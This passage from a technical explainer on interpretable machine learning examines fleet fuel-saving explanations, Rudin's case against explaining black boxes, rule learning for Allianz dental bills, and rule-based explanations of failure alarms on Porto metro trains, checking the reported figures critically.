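- Leave out any input with an impact on consumption of less than 1%.
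- Explain a day only IF its consumption is above the median of normal days for the same model and route type.
- Show an input only IF it differs from the normal median in the direction that experts expect to cost fuel, such as more harsh braking or less use of cruise control.
- Discard the explanation IF it promises to save more than 80% of the fuel.

An optional filter corrects curves that fall where they should rise. It sorts the days by the value of an input and drops any day whose contribution is lower than that for the previous value, so the remaining contributions never decrease as the input increases.

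The program then turns the explanation into advice. It replaces each input with a reference value (zero for events like harsh turns, the median of normal days for most other inputs) and takes the resulting drop in the input's curve as the estimated saving. *Vehicle Fuel Optimization Under Real-World Driving Conditions* (Barbado and Corcho, 2021), a companion paper on nearly the same nine fleets, gives the example of a vehicle that used 9.96 litres per 100 km on a highway day, 17 April 2020, when the limit was 9.35.

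| Input | That day | Reference | Estimated saving (litres per 100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average highway speed | 99.5 km/h | 75.7 km/h | 1.18 |
| Average forward acceleration | 2.41 m/s² | 0.48 m/s² | 0.22 |
| Harsh turns | 11 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Outdoor temperature | 9.5 °C | 14.8 °C | 0.07 |
| Abrupt starts | 9 | 0 | 0.06 |

The speed curve adds 1.05 litres at 99.5 km/h and subtracts 0.13 at 75.7 km/h, so slowing down saves 1.18 litres. All five changes together save 1.65 litres and bring the vehicle down to 8.31. Slowing down would be enough by itself, since it gives 8.78, but a delivery company may not want its vans to average 76 km/h on the highway. The changes also include weather five degrees warmer, which no driver can control, because the main study counts every input except distance and the odometer reading as something people can act on.

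The list also omits inputs that contribute 1.48 litres to the prediction. The model predicted 10.39 litres, 3.14 more than its constant of 7.25, and the five listed inputs contribute only 1.66 litres of that difference.

### Different advice for operators and managers

Fleet operators, who look after the individual vehicles, get a summary for a period such as a month. It covers vehicles with at least three flagged days on the same type of route and includes only changes big enough to matter. The program uses the median of those days to describe a typical bad day, and operators can also open the details for each date.

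Fleet managers see how many extra litres each vehicle model uses because of driving behaviour, and they can convert this into money and emissions. The figures cover all days, not just flagged ones. In the example above, the operator would see the advice to slow down, while the manager would see a total for the vehicle's model that excludes the effect of the weather. Barbado and Corcho leave testing with real users to future work, so nobody knows yet whether either group finds this useful.

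### What the fleets showed

The data cover about 495,000 vehicle-days from about 4,050 petrol and diesel vehicles between 2019 and 2021. The program flagged about 5% of the vehicle-days, and a tenth of the days served as test data. The table combines results from the two papers. R² is the share of the variation in fuel consumption that a model accounts for. XGBoost is a black-box model that adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

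| Vehicles in fleet | Flagged days | R²: EBM | R²: XGBoost | Saving: EBM | Saving: variant | Saving: CGA2M+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,552 | 5,772 | 77% | 79% | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 1,568 | 1,809 | 82% | 86% | 54% | 41% | 41% |
| 316 | 10,484 | 94% | 96% | 13% | 25% | 32% |
| 252 | 1,944 | 61% | 72% | 16% | 27% | 34% |
| 165 | 724 | 66% | 73% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| 143 | 2,003 | 85% | 90% | 37% | 50% | 29% |
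| 33 | 949 | 80% | 67% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| 20 | 349 | 63% | 64% | 13% | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 10 | 85% | 87% | 9% | 13% | 38% |

Barbado and Corcho call the EBM's accuracy similar to XGBoost's, which is fair for typical errors (8% to 15% of fuel consumption for the EBM and 7% to 22% for XGBoost). But XGBoost had the higher R² on eight of the nine fleets, by as much as 11 points. The three interpretable models had similar errors, between 6% and 17%.

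No model did best on every measure of its explanations. In the two large fleets, the variant's advice would bring 89% of flagged days below the limit, compared with 87% for the plain EBM and 79% for CGA2M+. In the small fleets, CGA2M+ did best, with 92%. Its curves always run in the required direction, whereas in the large fleets the filter kept only about 60% of the EBM's points and 54% of the variant's.

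The most informative measure recalculates the prediction for each flagged day using only the inputs that the business rules keep. In the large fleets, the error of this prediction was 26% for the EBM and its variant and 35% for CGA2M+. In the medium-sized fleets, it reached about 52% for CGA2M+. These errors cover only flagged days, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 6% to 17% for all days, but the gap is large. An interpretable model's explanations match its predictions exactly, but applying the rules makes those explanations less exact.

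### Where the 35% comes from

Barbado and Corcho put the potential fuel reduction at around 35%. For each fleet, they added up the estimated savings on flagged days and divided them by the fuel that the fleet used on those days. The 35% is the plain average of the nine percentages for CGA2M+, so a fleet of three vehicles with ten flagged days counts as much as one with 1,552 vehicles. Pooling the litres gives 32%. The same average is 24% for the plain EBM and 29% for the variant, and for the fleet of 20 vehicles the estimates range from 13% to 58%. (The paper's conclusion also mentions reductions of up to 88%, which can't be right, because the fifth rule discards anything above 80%.)

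These are estimates, and nobody measured what happened when drivers followed the advice. The curves show which inputs are associated with high consumption, but those inputs don't always cause it. For example, no input records the weight of the cargo, so the model may attribute extra fuel use to the driver when a heavy load caused it. Different additive models can also give different explanations of the same data, as *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found.

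Some of the advice overstates the possible savings. Barbado and Corcho checked how often following it would push a vehicle more than a litre below its catalogue consumption, which they consider physically unreachable. This happened on only about 3% of vehicle-days in the fleet with the most data, but the companion paper reports 31%, 34% and 39% for the EBM in three other fleets. For driving behaviour alone, the companion paper estimates a fuel saving of 12% to 15% in the fleet with the most data, a more modest and probably more useful figure.

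### When a rule hides a true finding

The business rules encode what experts already believe. Barbado and Corcho acknowledge that an explanation may contradict the experts because their knowledge is wrong or incomplete, but in many cases consider it more important that the explanation agree with them.

The paper classes average city speed as an input that raises fuel consumption when it goes up, and this can hide a real cause of excess fuel use. Petrol and diesel vehicles use more fuel per kilometre in crawling traffic than at moderate speed. Suppose a van averages 12 km/h on a day in town when similar vans normally average 25, and burns far too much fuel. The fourth rule removes speed from the explanation because the van's speed is below the median and the rule counts only high speeds as a reason for high consumption. The operator may still see the idling time, but not the slow traffic.

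The stage at which domain knowledge is applied affects whether engineers can find unexpected patterns. A rule that filters the explanations afterwards leaves an odd curve in the model, where an engineer can inspect it, whereas forcing the curve to rise with CGA2M+ prevents the model from learning the pattern. The first cleaning step can also hide real patterns, because a day of truly extreme consumption looks like faulty data and is removed before training.

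The companion paper compared the estimated impact of each factor with the range in the literature, for 77 combinations of factor and fleet. Of these, 44 fell within the range and most of the others fell below it. Four exceeded it, two for tyres and one each for altitude and lubrication. These four may be model errors or real surprises, such as a fleet that neglected its tyres. A company can guard against losing such cases by logging what the rules remove and having a mechanic check whatever appears often.

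### Rudin's objection

If an interpretable model does nearly as well as a black box, there may be little reason to extract rules from the black box. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that nobody should do so for high-stakes decisions. Her paper is the standard case against the methods in the previous sections.

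She first argues that for structured data with meaningful inputs, complex models often have no significant advantage in accuracy over simple ones. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models improved the predictions far more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, which could then be fixed.

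Second, she argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because then it would equal the model and the company could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation may use different input variables from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

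She adds that a black box with an explanation gives a company two models to troubleshoot, and that complicated models invite mistakes in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules that a program learned had similar error rates:

- IF age is 18 to 20 AND sex is male THEN predict arrest.
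- ELSE IF age is 21 to 23 AND there are two or three prior offences THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE IF there are more than three prior offences THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

Rudin suggests a law banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

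The earlier cases give her some support. On census data, a tree learned directly did about as well as the tree Trepan extracted from a network. In the fuel study, using an EBM avoided the problem of fidelity until the business rules brought part of it back.

### Is the accuracy really the same?

Much of Rudin's argument depends on how accurate interpretable models are, and the recent evidence on tabular data (data in rows and columns) is mixed.

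Some of it is strongly in her favour. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430 on heart-disease screening, where 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.8432, and the best model, a large pretrained network called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The EBM processed the 88,413 test cases in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

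Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting categories. They did not test black boxes, so their results help with choosing an interpretable model but can't show how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box.

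Other results go against her. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets selected from 1,053. Combining many different models gave the best predictions, but such combinations are very hard to interpret. Pretrained networks dominated on small data sets. One of them, TabPFN, learns from huge numbers of synthetic tables and then handles a new table without tuning. It came first on 42 of 54 data sets in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), and averaged 0.854 against XGBoost's 0.828 on 49 data sets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). XGBoost was the strong black box in the fuel study, so interpretable models now have to match stronger black boxes than they did then.

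Additive models are weakest where the outcome depends on several inputs jointly, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. On the XOR data from the ECLAIRE tests, an EBM without pair terms could perform only at chance level, much as plain C5.0 did.

Equal accuracy is common on tabular data, but a company can't assume it. Rudin's weaker proposal is therefore the more convincing of the two, because it only requires companies to measure the difference. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends starting with a simple model, moving on to additive ones, and checking at each step how much accuracy the extra complexity adds. In the fleet of 252 vehicles, a gain of 11 points of R² might justify the extra complexity if the company wants to forecast its fuel bill, but it matters much less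 if the company wants to tell drivers what to change.

### Where a black box remains

Images, text and raw signals have no meaningful inputs, so an EBM for KSB's pump recordings would be as hard to read as rules about single readings. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages in image recognition, where interpretability is harder to define, but she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument for interpretable models applies again where engineers can first compute a few meaningful quantities from the signal.

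Many black boxes are also already in service, or belong to a supplier who keeps them secret. An auditor can't replace such a model, and pedagogical extraction may be the only way to examine it. COMPAS is secret too, though Rudin notes that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it. She proposes changing the law so that companies no longer profit from secrecy, but that doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model now. Industry doesn't usually replace black boxes yet either. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) describes many studies that keep a black box for predicting ships' fuel use and add explanations to it.

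Her claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far. It holds for a simple account of everything a complicated model does, but a rule can describe part of the model's behaviour exactly. If a verification program proves that a network always stops the pump below 0.75 bar, the rule is faithful for those inputs, and the company still needs the network for all the others.

A company can also use different kinds of models for different cases. The insurer Allianz, for example, checked dental bills with learned rules and backed up the rules with a black-box model.

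## Classifying dental bills at Allianz with learned rules and a black-box model

Clients of Allianz Private Krankenversicherung, a German health insurer, submit scans of their medical bills for reimbursement. The company would like to process the bills without a clerk, which saves wages and refunds clients sooner. For a dental bill, a program first has to classify each row by type of service, because the refund depends on the type, and above all on whether the row charges for material. Neural networks and boosted trees, such as XGBoost, could do this for about 90% of the rows, using structured data such as the cost and the date. But insurers often avoid black-box models for such decisions, which should be transparent to both the company and the client.

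Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022) worked with Allianz to classify dental bills using rules that a program learns from past bills. The IT company metafinanz funded part of the work on Allianz's behalf. Two later papers added a black-box model and then extended the rules to the text of the bills.

### How FOIL and RIPPER learn rules

The programs FOIL (1990) and RIPPER (1995) learn rules directly from cases with known answers, rather than deriving them from a trained network. Both build one rule at a time.

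Suppose 100 rows are charges for material and 900 are for other things. FOIL starts with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers all 1,000 rows. It tries every condition of the form "input = value" and adds the one that best keeps the material rows while excluding the others. The condition "quantity = 2" might leave 60 material rows and 40 others. Adding "amount = 30" might then leave 45 material rows and no others, which finishes the rule. FOIL sets those 45 rows aside and starts a new rule for the remaining 55 material rows.

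Because FOIL keeps going until no other rows remain, a few mislabelled rows can make it add pointless conditions. RIPPER grows each rule on two thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third. It cuts conditions from the end of the rule to make this score as high as possible:

score = (p − n) ÷ (p + n)

Here p and n are the numbers of material rows and other rows that the rule covers in the held-out third. A rule that covers 40 material rows and 10 others scores 0.6. If it covers 70 and 10 without its last condition, it scores 0.75, so RIPPER drops the condition. After building a whole set of rules, RIPPER goes over it again, usually twice, and tries to replace or extend each rule. It can also use ranges, such as "amount between 20 and 50", which suit bills better than exact values.

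Each rule set separates one type of service from all the others, so there is one set per type. If rules for several types apply to a row, the row gets the type with the longest applicable rule. If no rule applies fully, it gets the type whose rule has the largest share of its conditions met. Nössig and colleagues rejected the usual alternative, which is to give uncovered rows a default type. One type makes up a large majority of the rows, and assigning it by default would give the client no reason for the classification.

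### Choosing the training examples

RIPPER needed 18.5 hours to learn rules from Allianz's data, and FOIL needed 66. Nössig and colleagues shortened this by choosing the examples more carefully:

1. A neural network, or a statistical method such as principal component analysis, compresses each row into a shorter list of numbers.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the compressed rows into groups, separately for the type in question (say, material) and for everything else.
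3. The rule learner receives one group of material rows at a time, plus a sample of the other rows drawn from all of their groups. It works on the rows in their original form, with inputs such as the cost and the date.
4. The program pools the rules from all the groups.

In tests on handwritten digits, the grouping split the images of zeros into straight, round and slanted ones. This helps because each shape is easier to describe than all zeros at once. The groups can also be processed in parallel.

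Learning rules from the compressed data would be easier, and Nössig and colleagues expect that such rules would be nearly as accurate as the network that compressed it. But the rules would explain nothing, because a clerk can't find a compressed feature on the bill. The hidden units in NeuroLogic's rules have the same problem. In the Allianz method, the network only influences which examples the rule learner receives, so anyone can apply the finished rules to a bill without the network.

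| Method | Time | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL, all rows | 66 hours | 80.9% | 50.8% |
| FOIL, grouped rows | 1.5 hours | 80.2% | 50.2% |
| RIPPER, all rows | 18.5 hours | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| RIPPER, grouped rows | 5 hours | 85.9% | 63.1% |

Grouping hardly changed the accuracy, but RIPPER lost almost 14 points of average precision. The average weights all types equally, so the loss must be mostly in the rare types, which barely affect accuracy. The journal version, *Rule Learning by Modularity*, appeared in 2024.

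### Using a black box to settle disputes

The rules were still about five points less accurate than the black-box models, which reached 91% in this first round of tests. To close the gap, Nössig, Hell and Moser (2023), in *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning*, combined FOIL, RIPPER and a black-box model that they call the decider. For the bills, the decider was XGBoost. The program handles each row like this:

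1. If FOIL and RIPPER give the same answer, and each has a rule that applies fully, that answer stands. The program doesn't consult the decider.
2. Otherwise, it runs the decider. If the decider's answer matches that of one rule learner, the program gives this answer together with that learner's rule.
3. If the decider matches neither, the program looks for a rule that supports the decider's answer at least partly. At least 70% of the rule's conditions must hold, and this share may be at most ten points below that of the same learner's best-fitting rule for any type.
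4. If no such rule exists, the program gives no answer.

Here are three bills with one row each. The rules are invented.

| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | IF quantity = 1 AND amount = 20 THEN treatment | IF quantity = 1 AND amount = 60 THEN treatment | no rule applies fully |
| RIPPER | IF amount is below 50 AND the row is first on the bill THEN treatment | IF amount is 55 to 90 AND the row is last on the bill THEN material | no rule applies fully |
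| Decider | not consulted | material | laboratory work |
| Answer | treatment, with both rules | material, with RIPPER's rule | laboratory work, with a partly met rule |

On bill 3, RIPPER's best-fitting rule is for material, with four of its five conditions met (80%). Its best rule for laboratory work has three of four conditions met (75%). Because 75% is above 70% and within ten points of 80%, the program outputs "laboratory work" and can show which condition failed. If only two of the four conditions held, the program would output no label.

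The 70% limit suits these rules because most have fewer than five conditions. A rule with four conditions can still apply when one is not met, which an 80% limit would not allow. At 50%, almost any digit would meet enough conditions to count as a zero.

### Accuracy and unanswered cases

The table shows the results for the bills and for two public data sets. One contains 4,601 e-mails, which the program sorts into spam and other mail using word frequencies. The other consists of small images of clothing, for which the decider was a neural network. The last three columns show how many cases got a fully applicable rule, a partly applicable rule, or no answer.

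| Data | FOIL | RIPPER | Decider | Combination | Full rule | Partial rule | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental bills | 78.7% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 77.1% | 21.9% | 1.1% |
| Spam | 82.5% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| Clothing | 82.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The accuracy of the combination appears to count unanswered cases as errors. On a heart-disease data set, for example, its 88.5% corresponds to 54 correct answers for 61 test patients, including two who got no answer.

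On the bills, the combination almost matched XGBoost and beat RIPPER by more than four points. When the program doesn't consult XGBoost, it gives the same answer as RIPPER, so the whole gain over RIPPER comes from the rows where it does. On the clothing images, the combination was more accurate than its decider, but that decider was weak compared with the best networks, which reach 96.9%.

Accuracy overstates how well every method classifies the bills because one type of service is so common. The average precision was 75.9% for the combination, 75.4% for XGBoost and 72.6% for RIPPER.

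### Justification and cause

Nössig and colleagues call their method end-to-end explainable because each answer comes with a rule. This is accurate for bill 1, where the rules both justify the answer and cause it. The black box plays no part, and anyone who has the rules can work out the answer by hand.

On bill 2, RIPPER's rule justifies the answer "material", since both of its conditions hold. But FOIL's rule for treatment holds too, so RIPPER's rule can't explain why the program preferred material. The program chose material because of XGBoost's output, which may depend on inputs that neither rule mentions. If a different date on the bill changed that output to treatment, for example, the program would answer "treatment" and show FOIL's rule, although both rules would still apply. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes therefore applies to the disputed rows but not to the others.

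The link is weaker still on bill 3, where the rule is only partly met. Partly met rules can support several answers at once, which is why Nössig and colleagues left decision trees out of the vote. The paths through a tree share most of their conditions, so for 70% of the handwritten digits, partly met tree rules could have justified more than three different answers. The figure was 7% for FOIL and 4% for RIPPER.

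A rule may also support a wrong answer. On the bills, 89.7% of the answers were right and 1.1% were missing, so about 9% of all rows had a wrong answer with a rule supporting it. Most of these errors occurred where the black box, XGBoost, decided the answer. When Nössig and colleagues used the correct answers as the decider instead, the program reached 97.9%. With a perfect decider, the program can fail only if both rule learners agree on a wrong answer or if it gives no answer, so these failures affect at most 2.1% of the rows. XGBoost must therefore have chosen the wrong answer on at least 7% of the rows.

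When Nössig and colleagues discussed the trade-off with Allianz, the company cared more about having an understandable reason for each answer than about being able to trace every step. Such a reason is enough for a client checking a refund, because the rule refers to facts on the bill that the client can dispute. It is not enough for an auditor who wants to know why two similar rows got different answers. For disputed rows, the program could show both rules and a note that a black-box model chose between them.

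### Finding inconsistent labels

The disputed rows can also help experts find inconsistent labels. Clerks may have classified similar rows differently, and any method trained on their decisions learns the inconsistencies too. Suppose a rule for material covers 50 past rows, of which clerks labelled 47 as material and three as treatment. Those three labels may be mistakes, or the rule may be missing a condition. XGBoost could also flag rows with labels to which it assigns a low probability, but the rule shows an expert which features the 50 rows have in common.

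Nössig and colleagues suggest giving such rows to insurance specialists, who could then correct the training data. They suggest this especially for rows on which FOIL and RIPPER disagree, because the features of these rows may be typical of two types of service. The paper gives no example or count of inconsistent labels that the rules uncovered in the bills, so it is unclear how well the idea works. Nössig and colleagues also expect the rules to make clerks' decisions more consistent, but they did not test this either.

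### Rules from the text of the bills

In *Rule by Rule*, Nössig, Hell and Moser (2024) concede that adding the black box meant the method was no longer fully transparent. They went back to using rules alone for the text of the bills. The earlier tests had used only structured data, which leaves out much of what a scanned bill contains.

In this method, each input records whether a certain word or short phrase occurs. FOIL and RIPPER need a great deal of memory when there are thousands of such inputs, so the program starts with a small vocabulary, usually an eighth of the full one, and enlarges it only when necessary. It measures the quality of each rule by a value of confidence:

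confidence = p ÷ (p + n)

A rule's confidence is its precision on validation data, which the program sets aside before training. Suppose the first rule is IF the text contains "ceramic" THEN material, and it covers 90 material rows and 30 others in the validation data. Its confidence is 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75, which is below the required 0.9. The program then doubles the vocabulary, adds the 30 wrongly covered rows to the training data and learns a new rule. This might be IF the text contains "ceramic" AND does not contain "polishing" THEN material, which covers 88 material rows and four others. Its confidence is 0.96, so the program keeps it. If five attempts all fall short, the program keeps the last rule anyway, along with its confidence, and the user can later ignore rules below a chosen threshold.

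Nössig and colleagues tested this approach on nearly a million rows of Allianz data, using the 8,000 most common words or phrases for FOIL and the 3,000 most common for RIPPER. The growing vocabulary cut FOIL's memory use from 205 to 127 gibibytes and RIPPER's from 214 to 165. The program gave an answer only if a rule applied fully.

| Rules | Rows answered | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
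| FOIL, fixed vocabulary | 178,910 | 137,564 | 76.9% |
| FOIL, growing vocabulary, all rules | 232,476 | 175,515 | 75.5% |
| FOIL, confidence threshold 0.6 | 155,634 | 142,798 | 91.8% |
| FOIL, confidence threshold 0.8 | 144,099 | 135,844 | 94.3% |
| FOIL, confidence threshold 0.9 | 119,635 | 115,697 | 96.7% |
| RIPPER, fixed vocabulary | 106,230 | 92,041 | 86.6% |
| RIPPER, growing vocabulary, all rules | 150,538 | 135,590 | 90.1% |
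| RIPPER, confidence threshold 0.9 | 84,815 | 79,702 | 94.0% |

The improvement in FOIL's precision came from ignoring unreliable rules, not from the growing vocabulary by itself. With the growing vocabulary and a threshold of 0.6, FOIL gave fewer answers than with the fixed vocabulary, but a larger share of them were correct.

Nössig and colleagues explain that they prefer no answer to a wrong one here, because automatic processing benefits the company only if the answers are almost always right. By that standard, the combination with XGBoost answered too many rows. It left only 1% unanswered and got 9% wrong. The text rules with a threshold of 0.9 left about half of the rows to clerks but were wrong on only 3.3% of those they answered. The two tests used different data, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

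The best threshold depends on how much a mistake costs compared with having a clerk classify a row. Raising FOIL's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 avoids 4,317 wrong answers but sends 24,464 more rows to clerks, so it pays off only if a mistake costs more than about six times as much as a clerk's classification. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 pays off once a mistake costs 2.5 times as much.

The confidence values may be too optimistic. The program adds wrongly covered validation rows to the training data, then appears to score the next rule on the same validation data, even though that rule could learn to exclude those rows. On film reviews, the FOIL rules that passed the 0.9 threshold were right only 84.8% of the time on new cases. On the bills, their accuracy exceeded the threshold, so the problem seems to depend on the data.

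Nössig and colleagues conclude that the method can classify half of the dental bills automatically, but their figures are for individual rows. If each row independently had a 50% chance of being classified, a four-row bill would be fully classified only about 6% of the time. The true share of fully classified bills is probably higher because rows on the same bill tend to be similar, but Allianz would have to count whole bills to know how many it could pay without a clerk.

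It is also unclear how much accuracy the text rules lose compared with a black-box model, because nobody had tested one on the text alone. Large language models such as RoBERTa had earlier been applied to Allianz's bills, but they also used the structured data. The 2025 conference version of *Rule by Rule* still leaves combining the text rules with the structured data and the decider to future work.

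Others have since tried language models on similar tasks. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026), a bill counts as "not evaluable" unless exactly one version of the billing rules was in force on its date. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) builds rules from the wording of health insurance policies, so that reviewers can trace how each rule applies. Rules built this way don't inherit clerks' old mistakes, though they can still misstate the policy.

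## Explaining failure warnings on Porto metro trains

Allianz could learn rules from nearly a million rows because clerks had already classified them. Like the pump maker KSB, Metro do Porto, the metro operator in Porto, Portugal, has little fault data. It wants to predict breakdowns of the air production unit on the roof of its trains. The unit's compressor supplies air to the brakes, the doors and the suspension that keeps the floor level with the platform. The trains have no spare unit, so a train has to leave service when its unit fails.

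*The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 170 trips were cancelled for this reason in 2017. The dataset covers 16 sensors on one train, recorded once a second from January to June 2022. It contains almost 11 million readings but only three serious failures. The company wants a warning at least two hours before a train becomes unusable, so that staff can take it off the line safely. According to Veloso and colleagues, fixed thresholds typically miss these failures.

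João Gama, Rita Ribeiro and their colleagues in Porto have worked on failure warnings for metro trains for several years. Their early system, described in *Predictive maintenance based on anomaly detection using deep learning* (2021), raised alarms without identifying what to repair. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024), they describe how a workshop responded to an alarm in a train's compressed air unit by replacing the wrong part. The train returned a few hours later with the same problem. Their newer system therefore attaches a rule to each alarm to explain it.

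### An autoencoder and a rule learner side by side

The alarms come from an autoencoder, as in Ren and colleagues' chiller experiment. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the sensor readings into a shorter list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original readings from that list. Gama and colleagues trained it only on normal operation, so it learned how the readings normally go together, such as which motor current goes with which pressure. A fault breaks these patterns, and the reconstruction gets worse. The system measures this with the reconstruction error:

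error = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (reading − reconstruction)² over all n readings

Each case is one compressor cycle, in which the compressor fills the air tanks and the train then uses up the air. The readings are features of the cycle, such as the compressor pressure in different phases or the highest oil temperature. The alarm limit is Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1), the formula from the fuel study with 3 instead of 1.5. Here, Q1 and Q3 are quartiles of the errors on the training data. A filter smooths the results, so only a run of abnormal cycles signals a failure.

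The autoencoder continues to train on cycles it classifies as normal, and the limit adjusts to them. This lets the system adapt to new conditions, but it could also come to treat a fault as normal if the fault worsens slowly enough.

The second part, AMRules (Adaptive Model Rules), runs in parallel. It learns to predict the reconstruction error from the same features, so it performs a continuous form of pedagogical extraction. It starts with a single rule that has no conditions and predicts the average error. After every 100 cases, it adds a condition if doing so would separate large errors from small ones clearly enough. Each rule predicts the average error of the cycles it covers. AMRules can detect when a rule's predictions get worse over time. When the autoencoder raises an alarm, the system shows the rule that applies to that cycle.

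Unlike the boxes around Telefónica's normal cases, a rule from AMRules shows under which conditions the autoencoder's error tends to be large.

### Why large errors need extra weight

A few faulty cycles among thousands of ordinary ones hardly affect the average squared error. A learner that minimizes this error may therefore never form a rule about the faulty cycles, although they are the only ones that need explaining.

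Gama and colleagues correct for this with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation. At most 1/t² of the values can lie t or more standard deviations from the mean. No more than a quarter can be two standard deviations away, for example, and no more than a ninth can be three away. Distance from the mean is therefore a sign of rarity, and the system shows each cycle to AMRules K times:

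K = |error − mean error| ÷ standard deviation, rounded up

A cycle within one standard deviation of the mean counts once, and one that is 4.4 standard deviations away counts five times.

### From readings to a rule

The readings in this example are invented, but the rule comes from Gama and colleagues. Suppose a control valve sticks, and the escape valves, called H1, open while the compressor is running to fill the tanks. Each reading is measured in standard deviations from its normal average.

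| Feature of the cycle | Reading | Reconstruction | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at H1 while the tanks fill | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9.00 |
| Compressor pressure while the tanks empty | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| Motor current while the tanks empty | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Highest oil temperature | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The squared differences add up to 11.25, so the error is 11.25 ÷ 4 = 2.81. If the middle half of the training errors lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the error is above the limit of 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.6, so the cycle is abnormal. If the errors so far have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this error is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so AMRules receives the cycle five times.

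The rule that applies is IF pressure at H1 while the tanks fill is above 1.5 THEN the error is about 1.5. A mechanic who knows the unit can tell from this rule to check the valve or its control, because H1 should not open during filling. The system outputs only the rule, with feature names like "B1_H1", and Gama and colleagues leave the translation into ordinary language to future work.

### The three failures

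Gama and colleagues explain one alarm for each failure in the 2022 data. The table lists these alarms beside the failure start times that Veloso and colleagues took from the maintenance reports. The alarm limit was 2.57.

| Failure | Start in the report | Explained alarm | Error | Rule | Error predicted by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak in a pipe to the brakes and suspension | 28 February, 21:53 | 28 February, 15:16 | 3.83 | IF compressor pressure ≤ 5.0 AND oil temperature ≤ 0.9 | 1.63 |
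| Air leak at the air dryer, caused by a control valve | 23 March, 14:54 | 22 March, 11:48 | 2.82 | IF pressure at H1 > 1.5 | 1.52 |
| Oil leak in the compressor | 30 May, 12:00 | 30 May, 12:17 | 2.74 | IF oil temperature ≤ 1.2 AND compressor pressure ≤ 0.9 | 1.61 |

The first alarm came more than six and a half hours before the recorded start of the failure, and the second came more than a day before. The third came 17 minutes after the start, but it may still have been useful because the recorded failure lasted until 2 June and the driver had no warning light for oil. The compressor's motor eventually seized.

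The rule for the second failure is the most convincing because it has only one condition and points directly to the faulty part. The other two are harder to use. Gama and colleagues associate an oil leak with high oil temperatures, but their rule for the leak only requires that the oil temperature is *not* above a certain value, so it includes the right sensor without describing the symptom. They also write that the system recognized the failures from the sensors for the drying towers and the oil level, but neither sensor appears in the rules they print.

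The predictions in the last column are all well below the limit of 2.57, so on average the cycles that satisfy one of these rules would not trigger an alarm. A rule narrows down where the trouble is, but a mechanic can't infer from it alone that the autoencoder would flag the cycle.

Giving rare cases extra weight produced rules that predicted errors above the alarm limit, but it did not make predictions of large errors more accurate. Without the weighting, AMRules produced four rules, none of which predicted an error above the limit. With it, AMRules produced six, two of which did. Gama and colleagues credit the weighting with capturing the failures, since AMRules alone captured none of them. But predictions of the large errors were typically off by 3.10 with the weighting and 3.09 without it, and both figures are larger than the alarm limit.

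### What the maintenance staff concluded

Engineers and maintenance staff compared the alarms and their explanations with the maintenance reports. The system detected every reported failure that took the train out of service. It also flagged other abnormal behaviour that didn't lead to the train being withdrawn, a set that Gama and colleagues call significant. The staff agreed that the model helped them understand behaviour that the unit's manufacturer had not described, and concluded that the equipment often ran abnormally.

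This is more contact with the intended users than Barbado and colleagues had at Telefónica, but the judgement came from people who already knew what had broken. Nobody measured whether mechanics find the fault sooner with the rule than with the alarm alone. Gama and colleagues also don't report the number of false alarms, which may include some of the "abnormal behaviour". They consider a breakdown on the line far more expensive than replacing a part unnecessarily, which justifies some false alarms but not an unlimited number.

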